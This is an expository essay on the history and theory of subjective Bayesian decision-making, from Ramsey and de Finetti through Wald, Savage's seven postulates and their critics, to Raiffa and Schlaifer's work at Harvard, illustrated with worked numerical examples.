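# Subjective Bayesianism and decision analysis after 1954: how an ideal reasoner was defined, measured, put to work and built into models of AI agents

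## Probability as belief and utility as preference: what was in place by 1954

Subjective Bayesianism is the view that a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something, and that this person should revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Decision analysis is the applied discipline that grew out of it. An analyst helps a client list the available acts, assign probabilities to what might happen and numbers to how good each result would be, and then recommends the act that does best on average. Both owe much of their modern form to *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Over the next two decades, statisticians and engineers at Harvard, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute turned the theory into a service that companies and governments paid for, while psychologists tested how far ordinary people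 departed from it. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted the influence diagram, a drawing tool that came out of this work, and use it to analyse what a trained system has reason to observe or control.

Most of the parts existed before Savage wrote. Different people had built them for different purposes, though, and they did not fit together.

### Frequency and belief

The sentence "this coin has a one-half chance of landing heads" can describe the coin, meaning that about half the tosses in a long run come up heads. Richard von Mises made this frequency interpretation precise in 1919 by defining a probability as the limit that a relative frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials (EBSCO, *Mises Develops the Frequency Theory of Probability*). The sentence can also be interpreted as describing the belief of a person who would as soon bet on heads as on tails.

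For coins the two readings usually give the same number. They differ for events that happen only once, such as the success of a company's new product. To a frequency statistician, that event has no probability, rather than one that is hard to estimate, because nobody will launch this product in this market over and over. He could place the launch in a sequence of similar launches, but many such sequences exist (everything this company has launched, everything in this price range), their frequencies differ, and the definition gives no rule for choosing one.

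Critics also objected that judgmental probabilities were unscientific. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician who taught statistics at Columbia University in the early 1950s and later helped found decision analysis, had colleagues who violently opposed them. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled their argument that people's opinions differ and that statistics was a hard science with no room for opinion. His training had hardly prepared him for this dispute. He told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that he did not think he had even heard the word Bayes in the year he studied statistics at the University of Michigan.

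The worry about opinion is serious, but the frequency definition has problems too. Any finite run of results is compatible with any limiting frequency, so no amount of data strictly confirms or refutes a frequency statement. The definition also doesn't help a manager who has to decide about the launch on Monday, because it gives no answer to her question.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave the interpretation of probability as belief a foundation in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet, and he stated axioms about choice that imply the laws of probability.

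The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar definition and presented it in lectures in Paris in 1935, which he published in 1937. He added the idea of exchangeability. A person regards a series of trials as exchangeable if she thinks only the number of successes matters, not their order. As results accumulate, her predictions will normally move toward the observed frequency. For this reason, Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with linking frequency to belief and making the subjective view credible to statisticians.

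### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule governs the revision. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis $H$ is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, what the person believed before seeing $E$. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if $H$ is true as if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds.

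Suppose a buyer has to accept or reject a large lot of parts. In a good lot, 10% of the parts are defective, and in a bad lot, 50% are. From what she knows of the supplier, she thinks there is a 20% chance that this lot is bad, so her prior odds on "bad" are 1 to 4. She draws one part at random and it is defective. The probability of that result is 0.5 if the lot is bad and 0.1 if it is good, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Her posterior odds are 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. If she then draws a second part and it is sound, the new likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, the odds drop to 25 to 36, and the probability falls to about 41%.

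The formula is a theorem, and frequency statisticians accept it. They also accept the 0.5 and the 0.1, since anyone can draw parts from a lot repeatedly, but they object to the 20%.

### Utility from preferences

To decide whether to accept a lot, the buyer needs a measure of how bad it would be to accept a bad lot or send back a good one, as well as a probability. Expected monetary gain does not fully explain people's choices, because they will knowingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed to explain such behaviour by averaging the utility of money instead of the money itself. Many economists of the 1940s, however, doubted that utility was a quantity. They held that a person can rank outcomes, but that asking how much better one is than another has no clear meaning.

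John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, found a way round this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They asked people to rank gambles as well as outcomes. In their example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an equal chance of holding tea or milk. If she chooses the coffee, she prefers coffee to milk more strongly than she prefers tea to coffee. Her choice shows this without her having to compare the strengths of the two preferences herself.

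A person's utilities can be measured by varying the chances in a gamble. The worst outcome is assigned utility 0 and the best utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $a$ at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $a$ and the worst otherwise.

In an appendix to the second edition, in 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the scale from axioms. In the form that textbooks now use, the axioms require that a person can rank any two gambles, and that her rankings are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). They also require that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it, and that her preference between two gambles survives when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. A person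 who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which for a gamble with outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

$$EU = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$$

Suppose a trader is indifferent between a certain $4,000 and a 60% chance of $10,000, with nothing otherwise. On a scale where $u(\$0) = 0$ and $u(\$10{,}000) = 1$, this gives $u(\$4{,}000) = 0.6$. Now he chooses between the sure $4,000 and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth $5,000 on average, but its expected utility is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, so to be consistent with his earlier answer, he must take the $4,000.

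Utilities summarise a person's preferences but do not explain them. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so they give no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The theory also takes its probabilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as long-run frequencies because they thought a subjective estimate would be no use for building a numerical scale. This reading works for a roulette wheel but not for a one-off event such as a product launch.

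### Wald: losses without a prior

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia, treated testing and estimation as special cases of choosing an act under uncertainty. His scheme has a set of possible states of the world, a set of acts, and a loss for each act in each state. A decision function is a complete plan that specifies, after every possible run of observations, whether to keep sampling and, if not, which act to take. A plan's risk in a given state is its expected loss plus the expected cost of sampling.

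Acceptance inspection is one of Wald's own illustrations, so the buyer can serve again. Suppose that accepting a bad lot costs her 100, rejecting a good one costs 60, and she can inspect a single part for free. She has four plans that leave nothing further to chance:

| Plan | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad | Worst case | Average if she thinks "bad" 20% likely | Average if she thinks "bad" 5% likely |
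|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept regardless | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Reject regardless | 60 | 0 | 60 | 48 | 57 |
| Accept if the part is sound, reject if defective | 6 | 50 | 50 | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| Accept if the part is defective, reject if sound | 54 | 50 | 54 | 53.2 | 53.8 |

The bottom plan is what Wald called inadmissible, because the plan above it is better if the lot is good and equally good if the lot is bad. The buyer cannot choose among the other three from the risks alone. If she has a prior, she can take the plan with the lowest average risk, which Wald called the Bayes solution. With a prior of 20% she follows the sample, and with a prior of 5% she accepts the lot without inspecting it.

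Wald did not assume that the buyer has a prior distribution. In many problems, he wrote, its existence "cannot be postulated", and where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. For such cases he thought it reasonable to use the minimax rule, which minimises the worst-case risk. Of the four plans, this rule again selects following the sample, which has a worst-case risk of 50. Wald also allowed plans that use a chance device. If the buyer uses one to follow the sample about 58% of the time and reject the lot regardless of the sample the rest of the time, she can hold her risk to about 29 whichever kind of lot she has.

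Bayes solutions nevertheless appear throughout Wald's work because of a theorem he proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). Under weak conditions, for any plan there is a Bayes solution for some prior that does at least as well in every state. Wald used this result to discard bad plans but, as Raiffa stressed in his conversation with Fienberg, never used a prior to choose among the good ones.

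A subjectivist will conclude from the theorem that every sensible statistician already acts as if she had a prior and might as well state it. Someone on Wald's side can answer that the theorem covers all priors alike and gives no reason to believe any of them. I think the subjectivist has the stronger argument when there is real background knowledge, as the example of the buyer shows.

The minimax plan is the Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, which here puts the chance of a bad lot at about 52%. A buyer who has dealt with the supplier for years might put that chance at 5%. By her own estimate, the minimax plan would then cost her 29 per lot on average, compared with 5 for accepting the lot unseen. In a later preface to *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequency school.

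### Military problems and three kinds of theory

The armed services did much to bring mathematicians to the study of choice. During the Second World War they recruited scientists, by Raiffa's account mostly engineers and physicists, to help with badly defined operational problems. This work, called operations research, began from what the commander had to decide. School algebra was often enough for it, and nobody worried much if a probability rested on judgment. The contracts continued after the war. In 1948–49 Raiffa, a graduate student in mathematics at Michigan, worked on submarine detection for a project funded by the Office of Naval Research. His job was to go to national meetings, listen to applied problems and turn them into mathematics for himself or his colleagues to work on. Because submarine warfare involves two opponents, he read von Neumann and Morgenstern, and soon afterwards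 Wald. Raiffa wrote this account some fifty years later and gets the title and date of Wald's book wrong, but there is separate evidence of the Navy's role, since Wald thanks the same office in his preface for sponsoring the book.

In a 1950 report for the project, Raiffa analysed the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If the players know they will play 20 rounds, for example, both betray in every round in equilibrium. Raiffa doubted that real opponents would play that way, so he put a subjective probability distribution on how they would play and worked out his best reply to it. He told Fienberg that he had not realised at the time how radical this was.

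Raiffa's report based prescriptive advice for one player on a descriptive model of the other, mixing kinds of theory that the field later learned to separate. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A normative theory says how an ideal reasoner would choose, and is justified by axioms that people accept as logical guidance. A descriptive theory says how people do choose, and is judged by its predictions. Prescriptive work uses normative models to help actual people choose better, taking into account the limits of human judgment, and is judged by whether the advice helps.

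An experiment in which people violate the axioms refutes them as a description of behaviour, but does not by itself show that they are wrong about how people ought to choose. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had already replaced the psychological reading in his 1926 essay with one in which the laws of probability are a condition of consistency for someone who acts to maximise expected utility.

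### The missing axioms

A normative theory for the manager with the product launch would have to supply both her probabilities and her utilities, and by the early 1950s no widely read work did so. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities but took probabilities as given, while de Finetti derived probabilities and took little interest in utilities. Ramsey had shown how to infer both from preferences among gambles, but Smith and von Winterfeldt note that his essays had little influence when they appeared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that a reader who disliked the frequency interpretation could axiomatise probability and preference together, but they left this for another occasion. Savage took up the task in 1954, seeking one set of axioms about a person's preferences from which both her probabilities and her utilities would follow.

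## Savage's axioms and what they prove

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) introduces his model with the example of a man who offers to finish making an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl, and he has to decide what to do with it.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
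| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Each column of the table is a state of the world, which describes whatever the person is uncertain about and leaves out nothing relevant. An event is a set of states. The entries are consequences, which can be anything that happens to the person and need not involve money. Each row is an act, a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

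The scheme can also handle further uncertainties and later decisions. If the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, he can split his two states into four. If a ruined omelet would force a further decision, he can replace the top row with several plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it is rotten". Savage treats a series of decisions as a single choice between plans.

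Any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act. With two states and six consequences there are 36 acts, and the man can perform only three of them. One of the others produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good. Several objections to the theory start from the fact that the axioms apply to all 36.

### The seven postulates

P1 requires that a person can compare any two acts, either preferring one or being indifferent, and that her comparisons are transitive. Someone who prefers a swim to a shower, a shower to a beer and a beer to a swim violates P1. Savage admitted he could not refute a person who was content with such a cycle. He reported only that cycles in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as contradictions in his beliefs did, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences.

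P2 is the formal version of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is considering buying some property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. Under the principle, he should buy now. Savage knew of no other principle of decision beyond logic, except perhaps P1, that people accept so readily. Raiffa, who came across the sure-thing principle in a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, told Fienberg that he embraced it wholeheartedly.

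The story depends on what the businessman would do if he knew something, and the model contains no definition of knowledge. P2 therefore mentions only preferences. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, a person's preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. Suppose a farmer has to choose between barley and wheat, and hail would destroy either crop:

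| Act | Wet spring | Dry spring | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | $30,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Wheat | $50,000 | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Barley, with free hail insurance | $30,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Wheat, with free hail insurance | $50,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

If the farmer prefers barley without the insurance, P2 requires him to prefer barley with it. The insurance pays only if there is hail, and in that case his choice of crop makes no difference. If there is no hail, he faces the same choice as before, so the insurance gives him no reason to switch to the riskier crop, though he may feel that he can now afford it. Maurice Allais and later Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which many thoughtful people violate P2. Savage himself violated it with Allais's gambles, then concluded that he had made a mistake.

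P2 also makes it possible to define preference given an event $B$. A person prefers $f$ to $g$ given $B$ if she prefers $f$ to $g$ after changing them only outside $B$, so that they agree there. P2 ensures that her preference doesn't depend on how she makes them agree.

Under P3, learning that an event has occurred does not change a person's preferences among consequences. An apparent counterexample is someone going to a picnic who can afford a swimsuit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the swimsuit, but would switch if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replied that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a new racket and nobody to play with, rather than owning a swimsuit or a racket. Learning the location gives her no reason to rank those experiences differently.

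Under P4, if a person would rather bet on the brown egg being good than on the white one when the prize is a dollar, she should not switch when the prize drops to a penny. P5 requires only that she prefer at least one consequence to another, which excludes a person who does not care what happens to her.

P6 says that if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, to anything, would not change her preference. She might, for instance, toss a coin so many times that attaching a calamity to one particular sequence of heads and tails would not change her mind. This rules out infinitely bad consequences. Savage observed that nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend treats their own death as infinitely bad, though some people describe it that way. P6 also requires infinitely many states,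 so the omelet table satisfies it only if the man adds something like an endlessly tossed coin to his description of the world.

P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If a person holds a ticket in one lottery and finds every prize in a second lottery at least as good as that ticket, she must not prefer her ticket to one in the second lottery.

The case for P5, P6 and P7 is partly technical, since they supply the structure needed to measure probability and utility numerically. *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, an early discussion of the book, warned that postulates strong enough to guarantee proper measures of probability and utility were unlikely to all be intuitively rational.

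### From bets to numbers

To find out which of two eggs a person thinks is more likely to be good, Savage proposed offering her a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good. He would also exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happened, so that she had no other interest in the result. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one. By P5 there is a prize worth having, and by P4 it doesn't matter which prize the experimenter uses, so bets of this kind rank all events by their probability for her.

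The ordering resembles a numerical probability in how it treats combined events. If $B$ is at least as probable as $C$, and $D$ cannot occur together with either, then "$B$ or $D$" is at least as probable as "$C$ or $D$". This follows from P2 because bets on $B$ and $C$ both pay nothing if $D$ occurs, so adding the same prize to both bets in that case cannot change her preference between them.

Ranking events from less to more probable does not by itself determine their probabilities. For three mutually exclusive possibilities, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put every combination in the same order as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Savage noted in his second edition that some rankings fit no probabilities at all, even when they meet all his conditions. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had shown this in 1959 for rankings of finitely many events.

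P6 solves both problems by providing a scale as fine as anyone likes. Suppose a manager regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. She would rather bet on the success of her product than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 than on the product. Her probability of success then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the interval, and in the limit only one number remains. Savage proved from his postulates that a person can divide the world into as many equally probable events as she wants, so he did not have to assume a fair coin.

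Savage therefore derives the numbers rather than assuming them. *A Summary of Savage's Foundations for Probability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with Cox's theorem, another well-known derivation of the laws of probability, which assumes that plausibility is a real number.

Savage derived utility last. He first showed that a person who satisfies his postulates must be indifferent between two acts if they give the same consequences with the same probabilities, whatever events produce them. His proof swaps consequences between equally probable events, one pair at a time, until one act has turned into the other. She can therefore treat acts with finitely many consequences as gambles with known probabilities. The postulates also imply the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed for such gambles, so their argument can be used to derive her utilities.

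### The theorem and what it leaves open

If a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there are a probability $P$ and a utility $U$ such that, for any two acts $f$ and $g$,

$$g \text{ is at least as good as } f \quad \text{exactly when} \quad E_P[U(g)] \ge E_P[U(f)],$$

where $E_P$ is the average weighted by $P$. Only one probability does this. The utility is as unique as von Neumann and Morgenstern's: any other that works has the form $aU + b$ with $a$ positive. Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered, to Savage's surprise, that the postulates also force utility to be bounded, with a ceiling and a floor that no consequence exceeds.

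Suppose the man with the omelet assigns utility 1 to the six-egg omelet and 0 to the ruined one. Having to wash a saucer brings the six-egg omelet down to 0.95. A five-egg omelet is worth 0.80, or 0.75 with the saucer to wash, or 0.78 if he has wasted a good egg. If he thinks the egg is rotten with probability $r$, the expected utilities are

$$\text{bowl: } 1 - r, \qquad \text{saucer: } 0.95 - 0.20r, \qquad \text{throw away: } 0.78 + 0.02r.$$

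He should use the bowl if $r$ is below about 6%, use the saucer if it is between about 6% and 77%, and throw the egg away if it is higher.

The theorem also covers evidence. Given an event $B$ of positive probability, the person's preferences follow expected utility calculated with the conditional probabilities $P(\cdot \mid B)$ given by Bayes' rule. But Savage's model is timeless, so these preferences describe a plan she makes now for the case in which $B$ occurs. It takes a further assumption to conclude that she will still want to carry out the plan after seeing $B$.

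The postulates do not determine which prior she should hold. Two people can satisfy all seven and disagree about the egg, the election or anything else that is neither certain nor impossible. Savage thought this unavoidable. He considered an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. Someone who treats those three cases as equally likely gives the mixed urn a probability of one third. Someone who considers the balls in order (white-white, white-black, black-white, black-black) and treats those four cases as equally likely gives it one half. Savage declined to choose between them. He argued that enough evidence will usually bring two people's opinions close together, but that for any fixed programme of observation, some opinions are so far apart that the programme cannot be expected to reconcile them.

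This makes the theory about as demanding as logic. A person can use logic to find that her beliefs conflict, but not to decide which of them to give up. A critic can fairly object that a foolish person with consistent preferences would satisfy the axioms. Savage answered that he had included every generally acceptable criterion of reasonableness he knew of and would welcome more.

The theorem also does not imply that anyone calculates. It starts from a person's preferences and shows that someone who knew them all could summarise them with $P$ and $U$. A cook who has never heard of probability could satisfy the postulates. Calculation matters when people use the theory normatively, as Savage intended, to check their decisions for consistency and work out hard choices from easier ones. Even then, humans fall far short of the ideal, because someone who met it would never be uncertain about mathematics,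 including the ten-thousandth digit of $\pi$.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

The probability in the theorem is unique only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, the game theorist Aumann (1987) challenged that condition with the case of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. If she dies, money will mean much less to him.

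Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that any sum of money is worth three times as much to him if she lives. A prize that he gets only if she survives has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The same prize on her death is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and on a fair coin toss it is worth 1. These preferences satisfy the postulates, since he wants more money in either state and always ranks the three bets in the same order. An observer who assumes that money has a constant value will explain them by giving survival a probability of 75%. The general reason is simple. For any positive weights $w(s)$,

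$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(s, x_s) = \sum_s \big[P(s)\,w(s)\big]\,\frac{u(s, x_s)}{w(s)}.$$

Rescaling the bracketed terms to add up to 1 gives the observer a new probability and a new state-dependent utility that fit every choice equally well. The observer cannot tell from preferences alone which pair contains the man's beliefs.

Savage's defence of the swimsuit example applies here. The consequences are "$100 and my wife alive" and "$100 and my wife dead", rather than just "$100", and each has a fixed value. But the construction needs acts that give the same consequence in every state, so one act must give the husband $100 and a living wife even in the state where she dies. In his reply to Aumann, Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious but was prepared to live with it. He thought it useful to be able to contemplate even being hanged without damage to his health or reputation.

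That is a serious drawback for a theory that defines belief by choice, because nobody can offer the husband such an act. *State-Dependent Utilities* contains a theorem that gives another way to recover his probability. It identifies a unique state-dependent utility without assuming that any prize has constant value. The theorem uses a new kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. The husband would have to say how he would rank gambles if a chance device determined both whether his wife lived and what he won. The question is still hypothetical, but every outcome he has to imagine is possible. Savage thought that asking people what they would do was appropriate when the purpose was to check their own consistency.

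A related problem arises if the husband can affect the outcome, for example by paying for a better surgeon once he has bet on her survival. Many decision theorists have thought that Savage's framework cannot deal with bettors who influence the events they bet on. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that the framework can be compatible with such influence, at least for describing observed choices.

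### Acts that a person cannot rank

P1 requires a person to rank every pair of acts. Suppose someone has job offers in Chicago and Paris and prefers neither. Savage's test for indifference is to add a small bonus to one option and see whether it settles the choice. If an extra $100 a year in Chicago leaves her as undecided as before, she was not indifferent. She has no ranking of the two offers, which violates P1 but involves no obvious contradiction.

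Savage saw the appeal of allowing for such gaps, but he conjectured that doing so would prove fruitless, with the theory losing much of its power and gaining little realism. He said that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter. He also conceded that the postulates imply something plainly untrue, namely that he could determine his probability for a Democratic victory at the next presidential election to any number of decimal places.

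Putting probabilities on probabilities does not avoid exact figures. If a person thinks her probability for an event is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, she can average the two and get exactly 0.3. Savage credited this objection to the statistician Max Woodbury. A more promising approach, which he mentioned in his second edition, replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities. In a common version, a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

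Suppose a manager will gain 100 units of utility if she launches a product and it succeeds, lose 40 if it fails, and get 0 if she doesn't launch it. If the probability of success is $p$, launching has expected utility $140p - 40$. If she can say only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the expected utility could be anywhere from −12 to +16, and she cannot use the theory to decide. Defenders of P1 correctly point out that she must still either launch or not, but having to choose is different from having a preference. Completeness is more convincing as a goal of deliberation than as a condition of rationality, because the manager's uncertainty gives her a reason to think harder about $p$ but doesn't mean she has contradicted herself.

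### Small worlds

Taken literally, the model requires a person to choose a plan for her whole life, considering every possible state of the universe. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice people isolate a "small world", such as the omelet table, and apply the theory inside it. Savage could not give criteria for choosing a small world and believed the choice depended on judgment and experience.

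The difficulty is that the consequences in a small world are uncertain themselves. In Savage's example, Jones is wondering whether to buy a convertible. "Having the convertible" looks like a consequence, but its value depends on whether he gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm part of the country. In the "grand world", which includes all his uncertainties, having the car is therefore an act. Savage worked out what happens if Jones ignores this. Let $h$ be the grand-world utility of having the car, which varies from state to state, and $g$ the utility of having nothing. The probability that Jones's small-world bets reveal for an event $B$ is

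$$Q(B) = \frac{E[h - g \mid B]\,P(B)}{E[h - g]}.$$

If the vacation has a probability of 0.5, and the car is worth 3 units with the vacation and 1 without it, then $Q = 1.5/2 = 0.75$. Jones can satisfy all seven postulates in his small world and still assign a different probability there than in the grand world. *State-Dependent Utilities* confirms that this is the same problem as the husband's by proving that, in both cases, two equivalent representations treat different acts as constant.

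The distortion disappears if the value of the prize does not depend on the event. A car, for example, is worth the same to Jones whichever numbered ticket comes out of a lottery drum. Savage thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he found no practical test for it and admitted that this was "ground for caution". His confidence seems justified for lotteries but much less so for business decisions, where the most important events often change what money is worth.

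Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, drew a more radical conclusion. On his "constructive" understanding, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. It is fairly close for a manager who has long sales records for similar products, but may not be for one who is launching the first product of its kind. Satisfying the postulates will not make it closer.

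The economist Ken Binmore, in his 2009 book *Rational Decisions*, defends Savage by taking seriously his restriction of the theory to small worlds. In a small world, a person can consider in advance every piece of evidence she might receive, ask what she would conclude from each, and revise her judgments until they fit together. Her prior summarises the result. She cannot do this in a large world, and Binmore denies that rationality requires her to behave as a Bayesian there. Restricting the axioms to small worlds makes them easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that they govern every rational choice.

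A small world can also be incomplete. Suppose the sixth egg turns out to be hard-boiled, a state missing from the table. Bayes' rule can't account for this, because it only moves probability among the states already listed. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends the theory to newly recognised states and outcomes. Six axioms connect the person's preferences before and after the discovery, and they imply three rules for revising her utilities and probabilities.

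Describing states in enough detail from the beginning to resolve all uncertainty can undermine the assumption that preferences are observable, as Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *States and Contingencies*. In the omelet example, two states and six consequences give the cook 36 acts to rank. Ten states with the same six consequences give more than 60 million, almost none of which anyone could ever offer the cook.

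## Bayesian decision theory at Harvard Business School

Savage gave reasons for maximising expected utility, but a manager who accepted them still had to do the calculations. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa, neither of whom had set out to study business, worked out practical methods for doing so at Harvard Business School between 1957 and 1961.

### A classicist and a closet subjectivist

Schlaifer had trained as a classical historian and Greek scholar. He spent the war writing up technical reports for an underwater laboratory, and at the end of it he wrote a long book on the engineering and economics of aircraft engines. The Business School hired him as someone clever enough to teach whatever it needed. He had taught marketing and financial control when the school's only statistician retired, and the school gave him the statistics course.

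Schlaifer had taken one course in calculus and none in statistics, so he read R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had developed the frequency methods taught in most textbooks. He did not read Wald or Savage. Raiffa told Fienberg that Schlaifer decided these methods did not address a businessman's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty. He built his own theory on managers' judgmental probabilities, without knowing that statisticians were already arguing about them. The story comes from Raiffa, an admiring friend, but Schlaifer did publish a textbook on these lines, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*, in 1959.

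At Columbia, Raiffa taught the standard methods of hypothesis tests, confidence intervals and unbiased estimation, but he gradually stopped believing that statistics should be about them. His colleagues mostly wanted to infer an unknown quantity from a sample. Raiffa, who had a background in operations research and game theory, was thinking of problems such as how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown.

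Raiffa made up his mind after finding the sure-thing principle in a 1954 paper by Chernoff. Chernoff credited the principle to another statistician, Herman Rubin, and used it to argue that someone who knows nothing about the possible states should treat them as equally likely. Raiffa had reservations about that conclusion but accepted the principle. He took it to imply that a sample should affect a decision only through its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results under each hypothesis. He was already a convert by the time he read Savage's book, though in that department he remained, in his words, a "closet subjectivist".

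In 1957 Harvard offered Howard Raiffa a joint post in its new statistics department and the Business School. He worried about how the statisticians would receive his views, and one of them, William Cochran, told him that he would grow up. Raiffa expected to spend most of his time in the statistics department because he knew almost nothing about business, but the Business School's teaching changed his plans. Its students discussed two or three real management decisions a day, nearly all of them involving uncertainty and conflicting aims. Bell (2016) recalls in *The Legacy of Howard Raiffa* that one mathematically trained student there could not see how to proceed when a manager put a key figure at "between 5 and 10 percent".

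Raiffa also met Schlaifer and became his mathematics tutor. Raiffa would explain some linear algebra in the morning, and Schlaifer would find a use for it by the afternoon. They taught an elective course together but disagreed about its content. Raiffa wanted to present the frequency and subjective approaches side by side, because students would meet both in the literature. Schlaifer doubted that businessmen read the literature, and thought professors should teach what was right.

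### Results that did not happen

An example in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows their disagreement with the frequency school most clearly. An experimenter runs ten trials, and only the third and the last succeed. A statistician testing the hypothesis that the chance of success is at least one half would, by the usual convention, reject it if results this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the chance is exactly one half.

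If the experimenter had decided in advance to run ten trials, the relevant figure is the probability of two or fewer successes in ten, which is 0.0547, and the result is not significant. If she had decided to continue until the second success, it is the probability of needing ten or more trials, which is 0.0195, and the result is significant. The standard unbiased estimate of the chance of success also changes, from 2/10 to 1/9, even though the ten trials came out the same way and only her intention differed.

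The likelihood of this sequence is $p^2(1-p)^8$ under either plan, where $p$ is the chance of success, so a Bayesian reaches the same posterior. The stopping rule can matter, for example when the person running the trials already knows $p$ and stops after ten if $p$ is one half or less but after twenty otherwise. The number of trials is then itself evidence about $p$.

A frequentist can defend the two answers. A significance level is the rate at which a procedure rejects a true null hypothesis in repeated use, and an experimenter who may stop whenever the data look good can push that rate far above 5%. This is a good reason to consider stopping rules when designing a procedure for many users, but it is much less useful to a manager who has these ten results and must act on them.

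### The launch decision in four moves

Suppose a company can launch a product that will gain $5 million if the market is good and lose $3 million if it is bad. The manager thinks the probability of a good market is 0.4. The expected value of launching, in millions of dollars, is $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.2$, and the value of not launching is zero. If she had to decide today and cared only about expected money, she would launch. But she can first run a test market, whose result is correct 80% of the time whether the market is good or bad.

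Raiffa drew problems of this kind as a decision tree with four moves, two of them made by the manager and two by chance:

| Move | Who moves | In this problem | Probabilities required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Run the test market or not | None |
| 2 | Chance | The result is favourable or unfavourable | 44% and 56% |
| 3 | Manager | Launch or stay out | None |
| 4 | Chance | The market is good or bad | Good: 73% after a favourable result, 14% after an unfavourable one |

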